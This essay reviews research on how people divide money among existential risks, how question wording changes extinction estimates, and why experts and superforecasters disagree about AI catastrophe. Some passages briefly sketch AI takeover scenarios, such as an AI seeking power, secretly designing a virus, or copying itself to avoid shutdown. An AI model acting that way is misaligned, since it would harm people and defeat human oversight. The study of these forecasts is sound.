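In the first experiment, 783 Americans imagined that they ran an organisation for reducing existential risk. They divided $100 million among three unnamed, independent disasters to minimise the chance that any of them would happen. For each disaster, they saw its probability and how much the full budget would reduce it. Each person did six problems from a set of 120. The researchers chose the set so that the best answers ranged from an even split to spending everything on one disaster.

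People spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is 0 when all the money goes to one disaster and about 1.10 when the three get equal shares. The average was 1.03, the entropy of a 50/30/20 split. The best allocations had an entropy of 0.83, about that of a 68/22/10 split. Investors similarly tend to divide their savings roughly equally among whatever funds are on offer.

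Participants gave more money to disasters that were easier to reduce, as they should have. But they gave too little extra to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. The researchers tried to capture this with a simple formula that gives each disaster a score:

score = 2.39 × (its share of total addressability) − 0.97 × (its share of total survival chances)

A disaster's share of the money is then proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. The researchers chose the two weights that best matched people's answers. Matching the best allocations instead would require weights of 2.98 and 3.63, so people gave addressability about 80% of its optimal weight and the chance of survival only about 27%. With the fitted weights, the formula followed people's average allocations more closely than the optimal rule did (a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.74).

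A made-up example shows roughly how much the mistake reduces the chance of survival. Suppose the three disasters have probabilities of 50%, 10% and 10%, and spending the full budget on any one of them would lower its probability by five percentage points. The formula predicts that people will spend about $37 million on the most likely disaster and $31 million on each of the others, which would raise the chance of survival from 40.5% to 43.5%. Spending everything on the most likely disaster would raise it to about 44.6%, so in this case people would still get nearly three-quarters of the possible gain.

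The average allocations may not show how individuals divided their money. If a different third of participants put all their money on each of three disasters, the average allocation would be even, although nobody had split the money. The researchers describe the evenness as a feature of participants' mean allocations, and their formula would also tend to fit an average of different strategies. They also tested whether people were adding the chances of survival instead of multiplying them. Someone who did that would spend everything on the most addressable disaster, which didn't match what people did.

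A second experiment presented the problem in ways meant to make it easier. One group of 797 people saw each disaster described by the chance of avoiding it. Another group also saw how many times larger that chance would be if that disaster received the full budget, which is nearly all they needed to find the best answer. Both groups divided the money much as before, and their answers had correlations of 0.83 and 0.90 with the original ones. The extra number seems to have confused people, since 59% of the group that saw it failed an attention check, compared with about a third of the others.

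Elga's team conclude that the wording made little difference. One of the tests they cite can't support this, because it found that the average share was the same in every version, and three shares that add up to 100% always average a third. They also ran a regression designed for such shares, which found no significant effect. However, the weight people gave to the chance of survival fell from 0.97 to 0.34 and 0.40 in the new versions, so the wording meant to help may have made people pay even less attention to that chance.

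The team proposes asking people to compare complete budgets instead of individual risks. For example, an adviser could show a minister several budgets, each labelled with the total chance that some catastrophe happens, and let her choose the one with the lowest figure. The experiments didn't test this, but it would remove the multiplication that people find hard.

The task was simpler than real decisions. The disasters had no names, so dread of AI or familiarity with asteroids could not influence anyone. Participants knew every probability exactly, which nobody does for AI. Each extra dollar did as much good as the last, whereas in reality the first $10 million spent on a neglected problem often achieves more than the tenth $10 million, which would make it sensible to spread the money more widely. The risks were also independent, but if an AI system could help a terrorist design a virus,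 work on AI safety would reduce the risk of a pandemic too. The participants were laypeople, and officials or the forecasters whom other researchers have asked to divide funds across risks might do better.

The probabilities in the task also ranged from very low to very high, and the mistake matters much less when every risk is small. If AI poses a 10% risk and pandemics a 1% risk, cutting the AI risk by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by 0.99 points, and cutting the pandemic risk by one point raises it by 0.90. Someone who believes those numbers can spend her money wherever it cuts a risk by the most points and almost ignore how large each risk is, much as the participants tended to do. But if she puts the AI risk at 95%, cutting it by a point still raises the chance of survival by 0.99 points, while cutting the pandemic risk by a point raises it by only 0.05.

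## How the wording of a question changes the probability people give

Elga's team told people how likely each disaster was, but survey researchers ask people to estimate the probabilities themselves. People's answers depend heavily on whether they give a percentage or odds, choose a phrase, or write whatever comes to mind.

### From 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million

The most striking example comes from a public survey that accompanied the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters argued about threats to humanity for four months (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). For the survey, whose results appeared in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100.

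Later the institute asked the same group a different question. People first saw ten events and their real probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Then they filled in the X in "1-in-X".

| Median answer for extinction by 2100 | As a percentage, without examples | As 1-in-X, with examples |
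|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The first estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. The figure of 1 in 30 million is for extinction from AI, though some retellings give it as the figure for extinction from any cause. Ezra Karger, the lead author, gave both numbers in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

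A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 15 million amounts to about 530. A government that weighed costs against lives saved would make very different decisions depending on which answer it used.

The second answer also looks odd, so it isn't clearly a correction of the first. *The Improbability Scale*, a proposal for describing tiny probabilities, puts the yearly chance of a supernova close enough to have significant biological effects on Earth at roughly 1 in 630 million. Over the 78 years to 2100, that adds up to about 1 in 8 million. The median respondent gave extinction from all causes, including nuclear war, about half that chance, even though such a supernova would not necessarily kill everyone.

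The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes hardly changed, from two-fifths in the first survey to half in the second. Dividing one median by another is crude, but the result suggests that people's sense of how AI compares with other dangers is much steadier than the probabilities they give.

### The odds or the examples?

The second question asked for odds instead of percentages and also showed people examples of very rare events. To separate the two effects, researchers would need four groups: percentages and odds, each with and without examples. The institute had only percentages without examples and odds with examples. People were also answering for the second time, and a few may have changed their minds because they had thought about it for longer.

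There is some evidence that the examples mattered. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the institute repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number left. This could be anchoring, or they could have meant "as unlikely as anything on your list". Someone who means that will give a different number whenever the list changes, so their answer is closer to an attitude than an estimate, as the dollar answers in the bird experiment may have been.

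Examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. He then told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does, and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The actual chance is about 1 in 50,000. One good guess proves little, but it shows how an example can help someone who knows enough to compare the two risks, as Rodriguez did because she knew about allergies. Few people have comparable knowledge about whether extinction by AI is more or less likely than a particular baby becoming president.

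Asking for odds may itself lower the probabilities people give. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader argued that people see odds mainly for rare events such as lottery wins, and percentages mainly for things like elections, where the chances lie between 5% and 95%. To that reader, 0.1% felt like a low estimate of extinction, but "1 in a thousand" felt like a high one. If others feel the same, they will give a much smaller probability in odds than in percentages to express the same opinion. Very small probabilities are also easier to enter as odds, because each extra zero after "1 in" makes the answer ten times smaller, whereas 1 in 15 million has to be typed as 0.0000067 when the answer is a percentage.

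However, one laboratory finding suggests the opposite effect. Denes-Raj et al. studied why people judge an unlikely event to be less likely when its chance is written as "1 in 20" than as "10 in 200", though the two are equal. By the same logic, 1 in 20 should feel smaller than 5%, which means 5 in 100. Someone who felt that an event was very unlikely would then give a higher probability in the odds format than as a percentage, but the respondents gave a lower one.

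So the examples probably caused much of the drop in people's estimates, and the odds format made it easy for people to give similarly low answers. Another commenter suggested testing this by showing one group the rare examples as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and another group odds for common events only, none rarer than the 1 in 100 lifetime chance of dying in a car accident. If the first group gave tiny probabilities and the second didn't, the examples would be responsible.

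The result also raises doubts about experts' estimates. A member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be weaker among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but as another commenter replied, an effect a thousand times weaker would still change an estimate enormously. Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the second question on either group.

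### How percentages go wrong

Most people answer a percentage question with a whole number, so someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million must choose between 0%, which means it can't happen, and 1%, which is 10,000 times higher than they believe. Many people who want to say "very unlikely, but possible" will choose 1%.

Some people give much higher probabilities. Karger recalled a podcast interview in which Lina Khan, then the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked about the chance that AI causes extinction. In his paraphrase, Khan said that she had to be an optimist and leaned towards the lower end. When the interviewer asked whether she meant zero, she said no, maybe 15%. People may offer 15% as a low chance of extinction because it is a low chance of rain, even though few of them would board a plane with a 15% chance of crashing.

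This fits a more general pattern in the research that *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* reviews, where people tend to overestimate the probability of events whose true probability is below 50%. Part of the reason is that estimates of small probabilities have little room to be too low. If the true chance is 0.1%, a careless answer can be at most 0.1 percentage points too low but almost 100 points too high.

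People also use "50%" to mean "I don't know", just as "fifty-fifty" in ordinary speech often means only that something might or might not happen. A researcher who gets this answer can't tell whether the person weighed the evidence and found it evenly balanced or never considered the question.

People who answer 50% because they have no idea can greatly raise the average. Suppose 80 out of 100 people say 0.1% and the other 20 say 50% for this reason. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is about 10%. A journalist who reported the mean could write that the public sees a one in ten chance of extinction, though nobody gave an answer close to that. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back to a probability gives about 0.4%, because on that scale the 50% answers no longer outweigh the small ones.

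The median is safer, but it also has limits. If 51 of the 100 people said 50%, the median would jump from 0.1% to 50%. If most people round one in a million up to 1%, the median is 1%, and no method of averaging will recover what they meant.

Two surveys can disagree even when both ask for percentages. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, mention an earlier survey of Americans by their organisation, Rethink Priorities. In that survey, the most common answer for the chance that AI causes extinction before 2100 was about 1%, but the median was around 15%. The tournament's college graduates had given a median of 2% for the same outcome. The samples differed, and ChatGPT appeared after the tournament ended, so the wording may not explain the difference. Still, a reader who sees only one of these medians could easily think the public's estimate is much more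 definite than it is.

### Rating, choosing and naming

Many pollsters avoid numbers altogether. They may ask people to rate how likely each threat is in words, to choose the likeliest threats from a list, or to name threats without any help. AI looks like a widespread fear in the first kind of survey and a minor one in the other two:

| Question about the causes of human extinction | Who answered | AI | Nuclear war |
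|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each threat separately (share who said "very" or "somewhat" likely) | Americans, 2023 | 44% | 70% |
| Choose the likeliest threat from a list | Americans, 2023 | 4% | 42% |
| Choose up to three threats from a list | Britons, 2023 | 17% | 55% |
| Name three threats, without a list | Britons, 2024 | 9% | 42% |

The first and third rows are from YouGov, and the second and fourth are from Rethink Priorities. The populations and years don't match exactly, but a drop from 44% to 4% among Americans in the same year is too large for these differences to matter much.

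When people rate threats separately, they can call several of them likely. A man might think nuclear war is very likely to cause human extinction, and that climate change, a pandemic and AI are each somewhat likely to. He would be among the 44% who called AI a likely cause. If he had to choose one threat, he would choose nuclear war, and even with three choices he might leave AI out. His opinions would be the same in all three surveys. In principle, everyone in the 44% could have ranked AI fourth.

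The rating question also had no deadline. Only 34% of the same YouGov respondents thought humanity was likely to go extinct within 100 years. So at least one in ten must have called AI a likely cause of extinction without calling extinction likely within that time. They may have been thinking of a very distant future, or have read the question as asking whether AI *could* cause extinction.

Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults to list, in their own words, the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and people checked its work. After the results were weighted to match the adult population, 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, and 25% cosmic events such as asteroids. Only 9% named AI, the same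 share as named natural disasters. In an earlier survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, which used the same kind of question, 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI.

YouGov's list produced nearly the same order, but it roughly doubled AI's share. That is more informative than it looks, because YouGov's respondents chose about two threats on average while nearly everyone in the later survey named three. With fewer choices per person, the shares on YouGov's list should have been lower, and for climate change and pandemics they were. Elsey and Moss offer two possible explanations for why AI went the other way. Perhaps people don't think of AI by themselves but find it plausible once they see it on a list. Or perhaps they do think of it, but worry that writing "robots" would look silly, and a pollster's list reassures them that it is a respectable answer. (A third possibility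 is that some of them wrote "technology", which the team counted separately.)

The limit of three answers can also create differences between groups. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, although the party's manifesto had not raised concerns about it. They were also less likely than other voters to name climate change. Elsey and Moss suggest that this may have left them with a spare answer to use on AI. If so, Reform voters might be no more worried about AI than other voters.

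People who don't name AI when an open question asks what could cause human extinction may still think it a likely cause. Open questions are therefore a poor measure of how likely people think a risk is, though they are a good measure of which risks come to mind.

### Stories, parts and chains

People's estimates also depend on how much detail the question contains. People commit the *conjunction fallacy* when they judge a combination of events likelier than one of its parts, as in the forecasts about Poland. Someone might likewise think it likelier that an AI system running a drug company will secretly design a virus, pay a laboratory to produce it and cause human extinction by 2100 than that AI will cause human extinction by then in any way.

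People may also give a higher total probability when a question is split into parts. Suppose a woman puts the chance that AI causes extinction at 4%. When asked about separate routes, she says 3% for an engineered virus, 2% for hijacked weapons, 2% for the collapse of the food supply and 3% for everything else, which adds up to 10%. Psychologists call this *unpacking*. It happens because each specific question makes her think about a route she might have missed when answering the general one.

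Her two totals can't both be right, but the mismatch doesn't show which is wrong. She may have forgotten some routes the first time, or exaggerated each one the second time. Rounding makes unpacking less reliable. If she thought ten separate routes each had a one-in-a-million chance, the total would be about 1 in 100,000. If she rounded each chance up to 1%, the total would be about 10%.

Splitting a risk into parts can also make it seem smaller if people are given the probability of each part. Suppose a report lists seven ways for a project to fail, each with a chance of 8%, and no two can happen together. The chance of failure is 56%, but psychologists have found that people tend to average such figures when they should add them. A reader who does so will think the chance is about 8%.

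When an argument depends on several steps all happening, its conclusion can be unlikely even if each step seems more likely than not. A sceptic might say that extinction by AI requires companies to build systems more capable than people, some of those systems to have harmful goals, their makers to release them anyway, the systems to seek power, people to fail to stop them, and the outcome to be fatal to everyone. If each step has a 90% chance, the chance of all six is 0.9⁶, or 53%. At 70% each it is about 12%, and at 50% it is under 2%. Multiplying the steps in this way is a useful correction for anyone who has just read a gripping scenario.

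Multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps can easily give too low an answer. Each number has to be the chance of that step *given that all the earlier steps have happened*, but people often judge the steps as if they were unrelated. Suppose an outcome requires six steps, and AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. Each step has a 95% chance if AI is hard to control and a 45% chance if it is easy. Someone who considers any single step will correctly give it a 70% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 12%. The actual chance of all six is 37%, because it is 74% if AI is hard to control and less than 1% if it is easy.

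Whoever writes the list also chooses the number of steps. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, but a sceptic who splits each step in two and keeps 90% for every step gets 28%. People also tend to avoid figures like 98% or 99%, even for steps that are nearly certain. The product covers only one route to extinction, so the probability of the other routes still has to be added.

Pessimists can use the same arithmetic. If humanity's survival required six safeguards to hold, each with a 90% chance, there would be a 47% chance that at least one failed. The two calculations differ only in whether they assume that disaster requires every step to go wrong or just one. The dispute is about which assumption is correct, and more careful multiplication won't settle it.

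### Better ways to ask

Researchers have proposed several ways to help people express very small probabilities, the most direct of which is to change the scale. *The Improbability Scale* gives an event with probability p a score of −log₁₀(p). An event that is certain to happen scores 0, and each additional point means an event is ten times less likely. Being struck by lightning in a given year scores 5.4, and winning the Powerball jackpot with one ticket scores 8.1. The tournament survey's two medians for extinction from any cause, 5% and 1 in 15 million, would score 1.3 and 7.2. On this scale, 1% and one in a million are four points apart, whereas on a line from 0% to 100% they are nearly in the same place.

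Another approach combines words with numbers. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a scale with verbal expressions placed near the numerical marks, designed for experts supplying the many probabilities in a medical model of the oesophagus. The researchers had found that people interpreted the expressions as intended, and they added "(almost)" to the most extreme ones to allow for very small and very large probabilities. That would help someone who hesitates to call extinction impossible, though it would not show whether she meant one in a thousand or one in a billion.

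In an online discussion, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a reader of the tournament's results suggested asking in stages. People would first choose a range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. They would have to think about the number of zeros first, and they wouldn't need to know how often lightning kills. The same reader proposed showing people what their answers imply. For example, someone who gives all biological threats a 1% chance of causing extinction and natural pandemics 0.8% is implying that four-fifths of the biological danger is natural, and might revise their answers after seeing this.

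Some evidence supports consistency checks. *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, cites earlier research which found that group estimates can become more accurate when people whose probabilities are consistent with one another are given more weight. A person who gives extinction by AI a higher chance than extinction from any cause would then have little influence on the result. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, because someone can overestimate every risk by a factor of a thousand and still be perfectly consistent.

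Researchers can find out which question format works best by testing different formats on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a large experiment of this kind led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov. Early results suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others, but they came from only a few hundred people, and Karger warned that they might not hold up. He expected examples from across the whole range of probabilities to help. He also said that nobody yet knew whether people do better by thinking hard about such questions or by giving the first answer that comes to mind.

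Such tests are usually scored with the *Brier score*, which suits them poorly. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of an event with a 10% chance, for which one forecaster says 0% and another says 25%. On average the first scores 0.1 × 1² = 0.1, and the second scores 0.1 × 0.75² + 0.9 × 0.25² = 0.1125, so the forecaster who called the event impossible does better. For rarer events, mistakes barely change the score. If the true chance is one in a million, saying 1% adds only about 0.0001 to a forecaster's average score, so she has almost no reason to work out the right number of zeros. A score based on the logarithm of the probability would give an infinite penalty to anyone who said 0% if the event then happened.

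This may matter for superforecasters too, because they earned the title on a different kind of question. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) write that the superforecasting programme was meant to help intelligence analysts judge probabilities better, which required questions whose answers would soon be known, and was never meant to estimate the risk of extreme events.

It is also unclear how well a question format that works for lightning would work for AI. Karger plans to move away from known frequencies gradually. After asking about deaths from lightning this year, researchers could ask about the chance that lightning kills a random person 50 years from now, when better forecasts or shelters may have changed the rate. People would still have a base rate to start from, though it would be less reliable. They would have no base rate for extinction by AI, so a format could pass all the earlier tests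 and still mislead people about that risk.

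## Why experts disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe

People who know AI well give very different answers to the same question, so wording can't explain all the disagreement. According to Field, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while LeCun puts it below 1%. Two opinions are too few to generalize from, but in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, dozens of experts and superforecasters were asked the same questions, had four months to debate them, and were paid for arguing well.

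### A contest whose answers come too late

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a plan to combine experts' knowledge of AI, climate or nuclear weapons with the probability skills of superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). Together, the two groups would converge on good estimates.

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part, about half of them superforecasters. Over four stages, they made forecasts, wrote down their reasons, and revised both in mixed teams of experts and superforecasters. They could win prizes for reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

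The organisers can score forecasts for 2030 against events, but forecasters would have to wait too long for prizes based on events in 2100. For later years, the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*. Each forecaster gave her own probability, then predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and closer predictions scored better. Suppose she thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100, but expects a median of 2% from the experts and 1% from the superforecasters. Her score depends on how close the 2% and 1% are to the actual medians, not on her own 5%.

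Reciprocal scoring, which grades forecasters on how well they predict other people's careful forecasts, assumes that they will do best by thinking carefully about the question themselves. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it worked as well as ordinary scoring for forecasts about Covid-19 policies. They doubt that it works for human extinction from AI, where extra effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth.

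### A gap between the groups, and a larger one inside them

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
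| AI extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and it counted a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction.

Many forecasters argued that killing nearly everyone would be extremely hard. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand people belong to tribes with no outside contact, whom an AI would have little reason to hunt down. This argument seems to explain why both the AI experts and the superforecasters thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe, but it explains little of the difference between the two groups, who disagreed far more about whether a catastrophe would happen at all. Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe suggests that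 the AI experts gave an AI catastrophe about a one in four chance of ending in extinction, and the superforecasters about one in six, though this is a crude estimate because the two medians may come from different people.

Experts in other studies can look much more pessimistic because they are judging smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continue. That study's examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, while the tournament's threshold was around 800 million deaths.

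Even on identical questions, members of the same group disagreed widely. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range, while their median of 3% was only eight times the superforecasters' median. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, and another quarter gave practically zero. Excluding answers of exactly 0%, the superforecasters' highest estimate was about 100 billion times their lowest. Quoting only the experts' median therefore hides more disagreement than there is between the two groups' medians.

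Four months of discussion did little to resolve the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the organisers' conclusion that "Few minds were changed during the XPT", even among the most active participants. Karger and colleagues argue that this would be puzzling if everyone had been carefully weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They don't claim that this makes the low estimates right, and sceptics can also look for confirmation.

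Reciprocal scores, which measure how well participants predicted others' forecasts, favour the sceptics less than they first appear to. The 16 superforecasters in the top fifth of their group on this measure gave a median probability of 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100, and the five AI experts in the top fifth of theirs gave 0.24%. But superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting each other, while the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts together.

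The link between good scores and low estimates may have another explanation. People tend to assume that others think as they do, and Karger's team found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts. Most participants in the contest gave low estimates, so anyone who assumed that others agreed with her would score well if her own estimate was low and badly if it was high. This would produce the link even if nobody knew anything about extinction.

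### Who took part, and what they had read

About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This probably raised the experts' median, because the movement is concerned with existential risk. Experts also dropped out more often (51% against 19%), and those who thought the subject silly may have left first. However, the 42% covers experts in every field, and the figure for the 30 AI experts could be quite different.

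A broader survey makes me doubt that selection explains most of the gap. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for one version of its question, about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The question covers more than extinction, so the estimates should be higher than the tournament's 3%, but they suggest that the tournament's AI experts weren't unusually alarmed for their profession.

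The AI Impacts survey may overstate researchers' concern if worried researchers were more likely to answer it. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise the survey for this kind of bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) instead raises the possibility that such surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. It's unclear whether this would raise or lower their estimates of risk, because someone who expects AI to transform the world may therefore expect it to be either wonderful or deadly.

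Selection can have large effects. Before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the audience answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, and their median was in the 40–60% range. They answered more than two years after the researchers did and chose from ranges instead of typing a number, but the main difference was that they had decided to spend an evening on the subject.

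Selection also explains only part of the disagreement. If effective altruists worry more about AI, they may have joined because they were already worried, or become worried after hearing the arguments. Neither would show that they are wrong, because the arguments may be good or bad.

Anchoring may also have influenced the experts' estimates. The tournament's background material listed seven earlier estimates and survey results for AI risk. Four were exactly 5%, and the others were 10%, a range from 0 to 10%, and 0.05%. The experts' median of 3% is suspiciously close to 5%, and the public's answers to questions in percentages and in odds show how easily the numbers people see can change their estimates.

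But the superforecasters saw the same list of estimates and ended up at 0.38%. Anchoring could explain the gap only if superforecasters resist it better, or discounted the list because so many of its figures came from people connected with effective altruism. Anchoring could also have lowered some experts' estimates. One participant who put AI extinction at 22% suspected that others hadn't wanted to go above the highest estimates in the material and look even crazier. To test for anchoring, the organisers would have had to randomly assign forecasters different lists.

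### Did the superforecasters underestimate AI?

A more substantive explanation is that the two groups expected different things from AI. Forecasters with low estimates argued that AI had disappointed its enthusiasts before and would need new breakthroughs. Those with high estimates pointed out that recent progress had been faster than predicted. Part of this disagreement can now be checked.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI, and the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows that superforecasters did so by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened:

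| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four results count for less than four separate successes because they largely reflect one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. On green technology, for example, the experts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green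 energy, but this made them more accurate only on AI. That is what you would expect if people tend to specialise in technologies they believe in.

Among the tournament's participants, short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with any of the estimates of risk by 2100. In the separate sample of the public, more accurate people tended to give lower estimates. The forecasters' skill was limited even over three years. Both groups were much more accurate than the educated public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that simply continued the current trend.

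Superforecasters who underestimated AI's progress may have reason to raise their estimates of extinction risk. How far they should raise them depends on whether the estimates were low because they expected slow progress. After the tournament, the organisers asked some participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly, would arrive by 2070. Under this assumption, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the 78 superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts.

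Hadshar takes this to show that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimates if AGI arrives. But the later question, as she quotes it, was about human extinction and didn't specify AI as the cause. The superforecasters' median for extinction from *all* causes by 2100 was already 1%. Their later answers may therefore have included other causes, such as nuclear war, and assuming AGI may have changed their estimates very little. Even if Hadshar is right, the experts' estimate is still six times as high as the superforecasters', so different expectations about when AGI arrives can't explain most of the gap.

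### Twenty-two people look for a crux

Perhaps the tournament was a poor place to change minds. Participants had to divide their attention among dozens of questions, and some later complained about team-mates who made little effort. One recalled a forecaster who estimated that fewer than 100 people will ever live in the future. So in April and May 2023 the same institute tried again with fewer people and a single question.

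*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in which 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics read, forecast and talked for eight weeks. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned participants were all experts, referred by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded the project. Because the organisers picked people who disagreed, the size of the gap between the groups doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. The project is useful for studying whether the gap would shrink and, if not, why.

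The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, left fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A permanent tyranny over a large, prosperous population would not have counted.

At the start, the median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe was 25% among the concerned participants and 0.10% among the sceptics. After eight weeks, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Persuasion explained little of even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement this time, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned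 participant spent 31. Each side could also summarise the other's arguments well.

#### Why the evidence due by 2030 may not settle much

Participants spent much of their time looking for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics unmoved by theoretical arguments said that a real demonstration would worry them, while concerned participants would be reassured if years went by without one.

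For the typical pair of one concerned person and one sceptic, the answer would be expected to reduce their disagreement by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The figure is so low partly because someone's estimate today has to equal the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she now says 25%, and sees a 20% chance of good news that would lower her estimate to 6.2%, her estimate should rise to 29.7% if the news doesn't arrive. Otherwise she already expects to be less worried later, and should lower her estimate now.

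Suppose a concerned person at 25% and a sceptic at 1% agree that a test has a 50% chance of finding a dangerous ability. If it does, her estimate will rise to 35% and his to 1.5%. If it doesn't, hers will fall to 15% and his to 0.5%. The gap between them will be either 33.5 or 14.5 points, which averages to 24, the same as today. Whatever estimates they start with, the average gap can't be smaller than the current one if they agree on how likely each result is. They can expect the test to bring them closer together on average only if they disagree about that.

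The two camps often made similar predictions about the next few years. In the tournament, too, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction. So the two camps mostly haven't found a test that could decide between them.

The concerned and the sceptics were also uncertain about different things. The questions that mattered most to the concerned were about alignment, such as whether researchers would make progress on it, and those that mattered most to the sceptics were about lethal new technologies and AI systems that seek power. Ordinary progress in AI's abilities and its economic effects take up much of the public debate but were weak cruxes. This is another reason to doubt that the mathematics results changed many minds about extinction.

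One of the most informative questions for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a trusted peer's change of mind suggests that she has learned something important. Conformity could also explain it, and they can't separate the two explanations with their data.

#### Different centuries and different starting points

Both camps expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median estimate was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need great physical abilities to do severe damage, or that many uncommon tasks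 would still require people.

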